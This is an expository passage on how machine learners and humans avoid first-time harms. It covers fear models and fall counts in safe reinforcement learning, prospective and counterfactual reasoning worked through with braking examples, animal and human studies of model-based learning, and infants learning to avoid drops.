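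Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts how likely a disaster is within the next few moves. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations, and the program never discards the dangerous ones. The program subtracts a multiple of the fear model's prediction from the estimated value of each move. In Adventure Seeker, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a warning of five moves sometimes came too late to keep the pole from falling, so they extended it to twenty. On the Atari game *Seaquest*, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same. Because the fear model learns from disasters that have already happened, it can prevent repeats but not the first disaster.

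In these experiments, Lipton and colleagues tested value learning but not policy gradients. But a policy-gradient learner that trains only on fresh episodes keeps no data from old crashes, so it could plausibly forget in the same way.

### Crash counts in robot training

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports how often three simulated robots fell during training: HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner; Ant, a four-legged walker; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog. It compares standard PPO with two methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, that try to keep the total number of falls below a limit. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

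| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with CPO | Falls with PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 17 | 9 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 838 | 3,586 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 37,364 | 12,859 |

PPO's 37,600 falls on Ant led to a final reward of only 259, compared with 2,698 for the best method in the study. Penalizing falls worked very well on HalfCheetah, where staying upright is fairly easy, but much less well on Go1. CPO ended up at 0.96 falls per episode on Go1, against a limit of 0.05, and had more than twice as many falls in total as PPO.

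Daneshmand and colleagues' method, which was the best on Ant, hands control to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot leaves a safe region. This reduced falls to about 15 on HalfCheetah, 866 on Ant and 830 on Go1. But the recovery controller also fell many times during its training. When Daneshmand and colleagues included those falls, their method reduced falls compared with PPO by 21-fold on HalfCheetah, 2-fold on Ant and 2.8-fold on Go1.

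The number of crashes depends on what researchers count as a failure. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a model-free learner reached top performance only after spending roughly 50,000 time steps on grass it was supposed to avoid. Its reward was not designed to minimise time on the grass, so a stricter reward might have produced a lower number.

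Researchers usually can't let a physical robot fail thousands of times, so they give it more help at the start. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot learned to plug in a USB connector during three-hour sessions, starting with earlier demonstrations and a recovery policy. Even with this help, it had about 15 unsafe events per session, or about one every 12 minutes, and finished with an 83% success rate. An earlier method had 35 unsafe events and a 68% success rate.

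In an older study, *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) took the opposite approach and collected crashes on purpose. They sent a cheap drone with a protective hull in random straight lines until it hit something. Over 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor environments, it crashed 11,500 times, or about once every 12 or 13 seconds. They wanted crashes because human pilots avoid obstacles, so a learner that copies them gets no examples of failure.

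An accelerometer detected each collision, and the researchers labelled the camera images from early in the flight as safe and those from just before impact as dangerous. They then took an image classifier already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs and trained it to predict whether the drone could keep going straight. Because this was image classification rather than reinforcement learning, one crash provided many labelled pictures, whereas a policy-gradient learner would have received a single score.

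Gandhi and colleagues tested the drone in six indoor spaces and compared it with people who steered it using only its camera feed, after a practice flight. In a hallway, both with and without chairs, the drone flew further before hitting something when it steered itself. In the other four spaces, including the two where it had trained, it flew about two to three times as far when a person steered.

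## How can a person foresee a harm that has never happened to them?

The people who steered Gandhi and colleagues' drone could avoid walls without learning from thousands of crashes, because they could look at the camera picture and work out what would happen if they kept going. This is *prospective inference*, in which a person predicts what each action would lead to if they took it now and evaluates how good or bad that would be.

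Suppose a driver is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a sign warns her of a wall across the road beyond the next bend. She will see the wall only when it is 30 m away. She takes one second to react, and her brakes slow the car at 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road. If she keeps her speed, she will cover 20 m before she touches the brakes. Stopping from speed v at a braking rate a then takes v²/2a metres:

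20 + 20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 20 + 29 = 49 m

She has only 30 m, so she will hit the wall. After her reaction time, 10 m remain for braking, and each metre of braking takes 2a off the square of her speed:

impact speed = √(20² − 2 × 7 × 10) = √260 ≈ 16 m/s

That is about 58 km/h. Physics gives only the speed, and the driver judges the crash to be bad because it could kill her. She can then make the same prediction for other speeds. The fastest speed from which she can stop in 30 m is the solution of v + v²/14 = 30, or about 14.7 m/s, so she slows down before the bend.

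Evaluation matters more when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance of ice beyond the bend, where she could brake at only 2 m/s². At 12 m/s she would stop in 22 m on a dry road but need 48 m on ice. At 8 m/s she would stop within 30 m either way. If a crash loses her 100 points and the delay loses her 1, her expected loss is 10 points at 12 m/s and 1 point at 8 m/s. She should therefore choose the slower speed, even though the faster one would probably be fine.

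Unlike the policy-gradient car, the driver can estimate the value of an action she hasn't tried. To do this, she needs to know roughly how cars brake and that walls stop them, but she didn't have to hit a wall to learn this.

### Rats that avoided a path before it had hurt them

A driver who says she slowed down because she foresaw a crash may have slowed down out of habit and come up with that explanation afterwards. Psychologists could distinguish inference from habit in rats because they controlled almost everything a rat had experienced in a maze.

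The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn a map of a maze, while his opponents held that reward only strengthens particular responses, such as turning left at a junction. *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a review of studies of learning without reward, describes an experiment that Tolman and Henry Gleitman published in 1949. Rats ran through a T-shaped maze with a different box at each end, and both boxes contained food. The experimenters blocked one side when necessary so that each rat visited both boxes equally often over nine days. They then moved the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one box and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later, they put the boxes back and let each rat run once. Of the 25 rats, 22 avoided the side with the shock box. If the rats had chosen at random, 22 or more would avoid that side in about one in 13,000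 experiments.

A purely model-free learner would have had no reason to prefer either turn, because both had led to food equally often and neither had led to a shock. The rats apparently combined two things they had learned separately: which turn led to which box, and which box was dangerous. They avoided an action that had never harmed them, although they had already felt the shock and so weren't foreseeing an unknown kind of harm.

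Other versions gave weaker results. In a 1951 study by Strain, 53 of 80 rats moved away from the end where they would have found the shock box, and they did so more often when they started close to that end. Seward used food instead of shock and found that rats chose correctly when they had cues both inside and outside the maze, but did no better than chance when he removed either kind. The rats' inference seems to have depended on recognising exactly where they were.

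Tolman's case also rested on *latent learning*, in which an animal learns something but shows it only once there is a reason to use it. In 1929 Blodgett let hungry rats explore a maze with no food in it. On the seventh day they still entered as many dead ends as on the first. Once he put food at the end, they almost immediately made as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. Some later experimenters failed to repeat this, and two of them suggested that escaping from a dead end could itself be a reward. Croake nevertheless judged that the carefully controlled experiments did show latent learning. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis, Duvelle and Grieves found that another well-known Tolman experiment, on whether rats take shortcuts, replicates poorly. That test was harder because the rats had to work out a new route rather than choose between two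 familiar ones.

### Spoiling the reward

Another drawback of mazes is that an animal may have special abilities for finding its way that it doesn't use elsewhere, so later researchers switched to levers. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats averse to the food they had earned and others averse to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever but gave them no food.

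That last step is essential because, if the lever had still delivered the spoiled food, the rats could have learned from each bad mouthful to stop pressing. With no food, they could reduce their pressing only by using what they already knew. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food. Both groups had equally strong aversions, so general sickness or caution can't explain the difference. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*.

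The rats may still have needed one unpleasant experience. Researchers usually spoil the food in these experiments by letting a rat eat it and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes several experiments in which a single pairing of sugar and illness didn't reduce lever pressing by itself. The rats had to taste the sugar again and find it unpleasant before they pressed less. Rescorla, however, found a reduction without the second taste.

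Balleine and colleagues found a likely explanation by training 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the rest did the reverse. After the sugar water was paired with illness once, the rats did less of the second action but no less of the first. In a follow-up experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action too. A rat can evidently know what an action leads to without knowing how bad the result has become. For the driver, this would be like knowing that she was going to hit the wall but not minding. People may not have the same difficulty, because they can learn from a description that a crash is dangerous. But foresight won't protect someone who misjudges how bad the outcome would be.

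Animals can also stop using what they know. After long practice, a rat often keeps pressing the lever for food it would refuse to eat, which is how researchers identify a habit. Practice is only part of the explanation. According to Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce a habit in a standard experiment. In another experiment, a 30-second tone signalled that food was available, but only half of the tones brought any. After about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats' pressing still depended on whether they wanted the food. When every tone brought food, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that an animal stops paying attention to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable, and reviews evidence that a surprise or a change of surroundings can make it take the value of the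 food into account again.

The same shift occurs in people. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes an experiment in which volunteers earned food by pressing buttons and then lost their appetite for one of the foods. Those with little training pressed less for that food, but those with extensive training did not. By this account, a driver might not anticipate a new barrier on her daily route, even though she could easily have predicted the crash if she had thought about it.

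### How often do people plan?

Model-based and model-free learning, which distinguish some machines from others, may therefore both occur in one person. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game to measure how much each kind of learning influences a person's choices. A player first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. On the second screen, the player chooses again and either wins a reward or gets nothing. The chances of winning change gradually during the game, so the player has to keep learning.

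Suppose the left symbol usually leads to a pink screen and the right one to a blue screen. A player picks left, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen, and wins a reward there. A model-free player becomes more likely to pick left again, because a reward followed that choice. A model-based player works out that the blue screen now looks good and that the right symbol leads there more often, so they become more likely to pick right.

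Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed both influences. They also measured activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that researchers had linked to model-free learning. They expected a purely model-free signal there, but it reflected both kinds of prediction, in roughly the proportions that best explained the choices. Researchers usually summarise such choices with a weight w between 0 and 1 for each player:

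value of a choice = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) cast doubt on the idea that a weight in the middle means people plan only part of the time, even in a simple game. It showed that planning hardly increased players' winnings in the original game. In a new version where planning increased winnings more, people planned more. A low weight in the original game might therefore come from a sensible decision to save effort.

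In *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare found that when players got more detailed instructions, their choices became mainly model-based, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. They also showed that a player who always plans but misunderstands the game can look like they are using a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, and many players did misunderstand it. A different objection is that people might plan whole sequences of actions and then carry them out without thinking, which would also resemble model-free learning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) tested this with experiments that distinguish the two and found evidence of both.

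So the 2011 result is still evidence that people use a model of what leads to what, but it doesn't reliably measure how often they do. The game is also very unlike driving towards a wall, because its rules are arbitrary and new to the player, and a bad choice does almost no harm.

### Physics without equations

Few drivers know the formula for braking distance, v²/2a, and no one calculates it while driving. In *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum suggested that people instead run rough simulations in their heads, much as a video game's physics engine does. In their model, a person starts with an uncertain estimate of where things are and how they are moving, simulates what happens next, and repeats this a few times from slightly different starting points. The more often an outcome occurs in these simulations, the more likely it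 seems to the person.

The driver at 20 m/s could start each simulation with an uncertain guess at how far away a wall is. If she guesses 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56 m in five simulations and the car needs 49 m to stop, she crashes in two of them and feels that the risk is about 40%. She would be more confident about a wall 10 m or 200 m away, because every simulation would end the same way.

Battaglia and colleagues tested the idea by showing people pictures of block towers and asking whether the towers would fall. Their simulation model matched people's answers closely, and it matched them better when it included uncertainty about the blocks' positions than when it calculated exactly what would happen. It also reproduced some of people's mistakes. For instance, people tend to think that a precariously balanced tower will fall even when it is stable, because most towers with slightly different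 block positions would fall.

Critics doubt that simulation explains everything people know about physical events. Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* (2016), argued that people often reach conclusions with far too little information to run a simulation. A passenger who doesn't know a car's speed, weight or shape can still be sure that it won't pass through a thick concrete wall, because a general rule about solid objects is enough to reach that conclusion.

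Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found a more direct problem with the simulation account in *Broken Physics* (2020). They asked people to rate how likely various events were in a physical scene, and people often rated two events happening together as more likely than one of them happening at all. Counting simulations could not produce those ratings, because every simulation that contains both events also contains each one. People probably use some mixture of simulation, rules and remembered examples. A driver mainly needs the right warning in time, whichever method produces it, but people's physical predictions vary in accuracy. McCloskey and colleagues found in 1980 that many students expected a ball leaving a curved tube to continue along a curve, when it would actually go straight.

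### Seeing, doing and imagining

The driver's foresight isn't counterfactual in the stricter sense used by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, though people often call it that because she imagines a crash that doesn't happen. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) sets out Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions with examples about medicine.

| Level | Question | Example | Notation |
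|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing X tell me about Y? | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention | What if I do X? | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | P(y given do(x)) |
| Counterfactual | What if I had acted differently? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(y if x, given that x′ and y′ happened) |

The difference between the first two levels is easy to see in driving records. Suppose someone observes 1,000 drives, with the following results.

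| Situation | Drives | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ahead, driver braked hard | 90 | 9 |
| Danger ahead, driver did not brake hard | 10 | 9 |
| No danger, driver braked hard | 10 | 0 |
| No danger, driver did not brake hard | 890 | 0 |

Drivers crashed in 9% of the drives with hard braking and only 1% of the drives without it. A driver who avoided hard braking because of this association would crash more often. Drivers mostly brake hard when there is danger, and braking then cuts the risk of a crash from 90% to 10%. If everyone braked hard on every drive, 1% of drives would end in a crash (leaving aside the chance of being hit from behind), compared with 9% if no one did. To choose well, a driver needs these last two numbers, which are the answers to the intervention question.

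A driver who foresees a crash is also answering a question about intervention when she predicts what will happen if she takes the bend at 20 m/s. She does not have to imagine a past event going differently, because nothing has happened yet. Oh likewise places the mental simulation of an action before taking it at the level of intervention. A policy-gradient method also works at this level, since it changes its own actions and records what follows, so the car learns about braking by braking. Karpathy is therefore contrasting two ways of answering the same question, one by prediction and the other by trying the action many times.

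### What a near miss can teach

A true counterfactual starts from something that has already happened. A driver travelling at 15 m/s sees a wall 37 m away, reacts in one second and stops after 35 m, with 2 m to spare. Afterwards she wonders what would have happened if she had been driving at 17 m/s.

She first uses what happened to learn about the conditions at the time. The car covered 15 m before she braked, so it took 20 m to stop from 15 m/s. Its braking rate was

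a = 15²/(2 × 20) ≈ 5.6 m/s²

which is less than the 7 m/s² she would have assumed. Perhaps the road was damp or her tyres were worn. She then changes one fact, her speed, and keeps everything else the same, including the poor grip. At 17 m/s she would have covered 17 m before braking, leaving 20 m:

impact speed = √(17² − 2 × 5.625 × 20) = √64 = 8 m/s

Pearl calls these steps *abduction* (inferring the hidden conditions from what happened), *action* (changing the one fact) and *prediction*. Abduction makes a large difference here. If the driver had asked the question before setting out, using her usual 7 m/s², she would have predicted an impact at only 3 m/s and underestimated its energy about sevenfold.

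After this inference, she can use the lower braking rate the next time she looks ahead. The near miss has taught her about a crash she never had. The policy-gradient car from earlier sections would learn very little from it, because stopping 2 m from the wall earned the car the same +1 as stopping 20 m away. If anything, the reward would make the car more likely to approach the same way again.

Cognitive scientist Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues tested whether people reason like this about past events. In *Eye-Tracking Causality* (2017), they showed people short clips of two billiard balls colliding near a gate and asked whether the first ball had caused the second to go through or miss. While watching, people looked along the path the second ball would have taken if the first had not been there. People who were asked only about the actual outcome did this much less. These eye movements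 are fairly direct evidence that people were simulating the counterfactual as they watched, though only for simple scenes viewed from above.

Gerstenberg's later study, *What Would Have Happened?* (2022), separated counterfactuals from predictions. Some people predicted whether the second ball *would go* through the gate without the first ball, and others judged whether it *would have gone* through without it. The answers could differ because a block in front of the gate sometimes moved during the clip, and only someone looking back could account for that. When another group judged what had caused the outcome, their answers closely followed the counterfactual judgements, not the predictions. People can evidently reason in both ways, and they use counterfactuals to decide what was responsible.

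Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for experiments in which people learn from options they didn't choose. A player picks one of two symbols and then sees the results of both. In *Confirmation Bias in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Palminteri and colleagues found that players learned from both results but gave more weight to good news about the symbol they had chosen and to bad news about the one they had rejected. Players can therefore learn from a loss they never suffered, though they don't have to infer it, because the screen displays it. Similarly, a driver who picks one lane may see a car skid in the other. Such experiments also suggest a danger in learning from near misses, since drivers who are biased towards their own choices could easily treat stopping in time by luck as proof that they drive well.

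### A program that works out the rules

Showing that people use models of the world doesn't explain how they build one quickly enough to be useful. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) offers one possible explanation, fully detailed in a program called EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). EMPA learns to play simple video games by working out their rules. It follows up on Lake and colleagues' argument that a learner needs a model of the game rather than just a set of rewarded moves.

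EMPA treats each possible set of rules as a hypothesis. A hypothesis specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses. After each step, the program rates the hypotheses using Bayes' rule:

p(rules given what happened) ∝ p(what happened given the rules) × p(rules)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how plausible the rules were beforehand, and the term before it is how well they predict the program's observations. If the player's character touches a red creature and disappears, rules that make the creature harmless predict this very badly, and EMPA can drop them after one death. The rule that replaces them then applies to every red creature on every level. A model-free learner might have to die many times, partly because it may not recognise the same creature when it appears elsewhere on the screen.

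EMPA chooses its moves by simulating the game under the most probable set of rules and searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a win. Since a win may be dozens of moves away, the program also favors sequences that reach subgoals, such as picking up a key, or get closer to them. It plans further ahead when the game is predictable and less far when things are changing quickly. Like the driver, it predicts what its actions would lead to and evaluates the results, but it does so over many steps.

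Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games and compared it with 300 people. They also tested two deep reinforcement-learning programs, Double DQN and Rainbow, which are both improved versions of the DQN from the *Frostbite* comparison. They scored each player's learning efficiency as

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 100,000 steps scores 0.000008, which is 625 times lower.

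EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. It did better than people on about two thirds of the games and worse on about a third. Double DQN was less efficient than people by a factor of more than 100 on 67 games, more than 1,000 on 45 and more than 10,000 on 22. Rainbow was no better on average.

One of the games, *Zelda*, resembles the problem of the wall because the player has to collect a key and reach an exit while avoiding fast, dangerous creatures. People and EMPA could finish it within 500 steps. Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million. In *Butterflies*, where the player has to catch the butterflies before they reach all the cocoons, Double DQN learned the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps. It then failed the last level because the obstacles were arranged slightly differently, which caused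 no trouble for people or EMPA.

These ratios don't measure how good the learning rules are in general. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, and at that point the deep-learning programs were still moving at random by design. Tsividis and colleagues used the programs to estimate how much human-like knowledge could improve efficiency, and didn't regard them as serious rivals to EMPA as accounts of human learning. They estimated an improvement of up to a thousandfold for this limited class of games.

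EMPA also starts with a great deal of built-in knowledge. It receives a list of the objects, their positions and their contacts, so it doesn't have to find them in a picture. It writes its hypotheses in part of the Video Game Description Language, the same language the games' designers used to write the real rules. That language already has concepts for pushing, picking up and destroying. EMPA still has plenty to learn, because ten kinds of object allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules. But those sets are guaranteed to include one close to the real rules, while a driver has no such guarantee about the hypotheses they can form about the real world.

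EMPA needed both planning and exploration. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced the program's exploration with mostly random moves, it failed badly in games where the player has to do several things in the right order before learning how to win. It had a good set of concepts for describing rules, but it couldn't learn the rules if it never reached the events that would reveal them.

The way EMPA explores also limits what we can learn from it about avoiding a first disaster. The most informative event is usually the first contact between two kinds of object, so the program plans such contacts, including ones with its own character. In a game with deadly creatures, it may therefore move its character into one on purpose to test the result. It starts with the assumption that some objects destroy others, but it has to learn which ones.

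## Where does human knowledge of danger come from?

A new driver starts with far more than EMPA, which starts with a few built-in concepts. Before they first drive, adults have spent years bumping into furniture, watching other people and hearing warnings. They have also inherited brains that evolved in a world of solid objects. A reviewer called Lake and colleagues' comparison of people and machines unfair because of head starts like these.

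If the objection is right, people should do much worse at a task when their knowledge no longer helps. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this by redrawing a video game.

### Hiding what players know

The player moves a figure up ladders and along platforms to fetch a key, then reach a door. The figure dies if it touches a pink monster, jumps on spikes or falls off the bottom. The researchers changed the pictures to hide different kinds of knowledge, but kept the layout, rules and shortest route the same. They recruited 120 new players online for each version and told them to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but did not tell them the goal.

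| What the player sees | Average deaths | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for the monster and spikes | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among dummy blocks | 20.2 | 7.7 |
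| All these visual cues hidden | about 40 | about 20 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game reached the key before the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players had evidently learned from the pictures what to aim for as well as what to avoid.

Dividing deaths by minutes gives about 1.8 deaths a minute in the original game, 2.0 with all the cues hidden, and between 1.9 and 2.6 in the other versions in the table. Most of the extra deaths therefore came from playing for longer, although each death also lengthens the game by sending the player back. Knowing what things are seems to have protected players largely by letting them finish sooner. The averages may understate how hard the hardest version was, because many players gave up even though Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

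To check whether the new pictures were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran a learning program on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. The program was "curious", meaning it earned extra reward for reaching events it had failed to predict. It needed about 4 million actions whether or not the pictures showed what things were. Hiding which things were objects, or where the figure could walk, made no significant difference either. It needed nearly twice as many actions only when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the program's convolutional network, which gave it a little useful knowledge from the start by treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

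On the same small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary pictures, roughly 1,300 times fewer than the program. With uninformative pictures, they needed about 6,500, roughly 600 times fewer than the program. Hiding the pictures' meaning roughly halved the human advantage, but it remained large.

Those players still knew that things fall, that games have goals and how arrow keys work. In the larger game, turning gravity sideways or reversing the keys raised the average time to about three minutes. The researchers also built a version with hidden cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard to finish, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Nobody can test an adult who has no prior knowledge, so these experiments can't show how much of the gap would remain without it.

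The objection therefore holds, but we still need to explain why drivers avoid walls they have never hit at speed. If people had acquired their knowledge through thousands of earlier injuries, they would have gone through as many bad outcomes as the program, only sooner. We also need to account for different kinds of knowledge, because someone can tend to avoid a thing without predicting what it would do, or predict an event without judging how bad it would be.

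### Inherited defences

The psychologist Robert Bolles argued in 1970 that an animal's first encounter with a predator may kill it, so learning from punishment can't be its main protection in the wild. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes his alternative, in which a frightened animal relies on a small set of inherited *species-specific defence reactions*, such as fleeing, freezing or fighting. Because it already has these reactions, it needs to learn only that something signals danger.

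As *Safety out of control* explains, Bolles thought that an animal that seems to learn quickly how to avoid danger is mostly doing what it would have done anyway. This explains why rats learn to avoid a shock much faster by running than by moving their tails. It also fits their slower progress when they have to rear up on a wheel instead of running on it. But rats do eventually learn to rear up, so inherited reactions can't fully explain how they learn to avoid shocks. These reactions can also cause harm. In one experiment, squirrel monkeys received shocks for pulling at a restraint, but the shocks made them pull, and they apparently couldn't stop.

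Some animals also inherit the ability to recognise a danger. Mice and deer avoid places that smell of certain chemicals in predators' urine, even if they have never met the predator. Krypotos and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had yet shown a similar effect in humans. Inherited recognition may need experience to work well. *Why and how the early-life environment affects development of coping behaviours* describes how captive-bred angelfish that had never met a predator responded less appropriately to signs of one than experienced wild-bred fish did. The two groups differed in both breeding and experience, so the comparison doesn't show how much each mattered.

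An animal can also inherit the judgement that something is bad and then learn what predicts it. *Social learning through associative processes* models a young animal that finds warning calls very unpleasant from birth but has no feelings about predators. When an experienced companion gives the call near a predator, the young animal can connect the two. The model's assumptions rest on the fact that a young rabbit must escape the first time to survive, while a young fox can fail at many hunts and still improve. According to *The effect of turbidity on recognition and generalization of predators and non-predators*, many real prey species learn to recognise a predator from a single event, although such fast learners must also risk becoming afraid of harmless animals.

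Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, use an equation from the ecologists Lima and Dill that shows where different defences help:

P(killed) = 1 − e^(−αdT)

Here α is how often the animal meets a predator, d is the chance that a meeting is fatal, and T is the time spent at risk. An animal that meets a predator once every 100 hours, with a one-in-five chance of dying each time, has a 63% chance of dying within 500 hours. Halving either α or d reduces this to 39%. Fleeing and fighting mainly lower d, while predicting where predators will be lowers α. Mobbs and colleagues speculate that modern humans rely especially heavily on prediction and learning.

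Most animals flee from objects that loom towards them, so a driver may well flinch when a wall fills the windscreen. But pressing a pedal is not an inherited reaction, and the driver needs to know about the wall long before a reflex could help.

### Babies at the edge of a drop

A fear of heights seems likely to be inherited, because falls have always been dangerous. The classic test uses Gibson and Walk's *visual cliff*, a large table with a transparent top. Patterned tiles lie directly under the surface on the shallow side and about 1.2 m below it on the deep side, so a baby sees a drop but can't fall. Gibson and Walk concluded that babies avoid the deep side as soon as they can be tested. But babies have to crawl to take this test, and by then they have some experience of moving around.

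*The role of locomotion in psychological development* reviews evidence that crawling experience is important for learning to avoid heights. Mothers report that babies who have just begun to crawl would fall off beds and changing tables if nobody stopped them. Within two to four weeks of starting to crawl, babies avoid such drops. Better depth perception can't explain the change, because babies can perceive depth two or three months before they become wary of heights. In one study, an experimenter lowered six-month-olds who couldn't yet crawl towards each half of a glass-topped table with an apparent drop under one half. The babies stretched out their arms to meet the shallow half but not the deep half, so they could tell that one surface was further away. They still landed happily on their bellies on the deep half.

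Falls don't explain the change either, since studies have found little or no relation between how much babies have fallen and whether they avoid heights. Researchers gave babies who couldn't crawl a motorised cart that moved forward when they pulled a joystick. On the visual cliff, these babies' heart rates differed more between the deep and shallow sides than those of babies who had not driven the cart, so moving across a floor had made them warier of a drop.

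Babies may become wary of drops because they feel unsteady at the edge. When people move forward, they use the scene streaming past in their peripheral vision to keep their balance, and babies learn to do this by moving themselves. At a drop, the nearest visible surface is far away, so this flow almost disappears. The cart experiment supports this explanation, because the babies' greater wariness depended on how strongly they had come to respond to such flow.

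Adolph and colleagues found that babies have to learn about drops separately in each new posture. Adolph (2000) challenged the idea that babies learn a general fear of heights, since such a fear should make them avoid drops in any posture. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with real drops, in which an adult stood ready to catch the babies. Twelve-month-olds with plenty of crawling experience refused to crawl over dangerous edges. Babies of the same age who had just started walking stepped over the edge of a 90 cm drop, which was taller than they were, in half of their attempts.

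Most new walkers have been crawling for months, so they must not have carried over what they learned while crawling. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that babies avoid a drop because they perceive that they can't get down it, and that there is no compelling evidence that they fear heights. The heart-rate results make it hard to rule out emotion completely. But babies learn mostly by moving around, without a serious fall, whether they are learning to feel unsteady or to judge what their bodies can do.

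### Seventeen falls an hour

Babies have plenty of minor falls. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* recorded children aged 12 to 19 months during free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, or about one fall every 140 steps.

These falls do little harm. Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking and falling* that babies are short, light and slow, so they fall with about one-eighteenth of the energy they would have at an adult's size and speed. They usually land on their hands, legs or bottoms and go back to playing within two seconds. In over 90% of falls, the baby doesn't fuss and no adult shows concern. Only about 3% of babies ever have a fall that needs medical attention.

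Nobody can raise the same baby twice with different penalties for falling, so Ossmy and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk along paths that 75 real babies had taken. They varied the penalty for a fall from zero to 100 times the standard value. Across 12,500 simulations, the robot walked furthest and best after training with no penalty, and worst after training with the largest. A low penalty helped even more on new paths. Even with no penalty, falling slowed the robot down and so reduced its reward for reaching places. The result suggests that mild consequences can be enough for learning, and that harsher ones interfere with practice.

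Young children are slow to learn from falling, even when they fall repeatedly in the same place. In *Learning from falling*, Joh and Adolph (2006) had children and adults walk into a clearly marked pit of soft foam. Adults learned to avoid it after a single fall. Children in all five age groups, from 15 to 39 months, needed several attempts, though more of the older ones learned after one fall.

Babies survive this slow learning partly because adults watch over them, but this protection is imperfect. In an Italian study, *Unintentional injuries and potential determinants of falls in young children*, parents of 2,896 children reported that about 26% of the children had at least one accidental injury in their first year. Falls from raised surfaces caused 77% of those injuries. The 26% is much higher than the 3% above, probably because many injuries don't need a doctor. The falls also show that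 babies aren't born with a reliable ability to keep away from edges.

### From a small fall to a large crash

A baby who expects to fall may still not know how much a fall could hurt. *Toddlers are afraid of falling but not of heights* (Jarrett, 2013) describes an experiment by Kretch and Adolph in which 37 children aged 14 months could walk across bridges of different widths. The drop beneath was either 17 cm, about knee height, or 71 cm, nearly their full height. The children were more careful on narrow bridges and refused to cross the narrowest, but the depth of the drop made no difference. They could tell the drops apart, since those who refused to cross would climb down into the shallow gap but not the deep one. When deciding whether to cross, they seemed to consider the chance of falling but not how bad the fall would be.

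Adults can take severity into account, even for accidents far worse than any they have had. Someone who falls half a metre from a chair hits the floor at about 3 m/s. The driver who took the bend too fast in the earlier example would have hit the wall at 16 m/s, the speed a body reaches by falling about 13 m. Each kilogram of her body would have had about 26 times as much kinetic energy as in the fall from the chair. Her seat belt and the car's crumpling front would have reduced the force on her, but she would still have had good reason to expect an injury far worse than a bruise.

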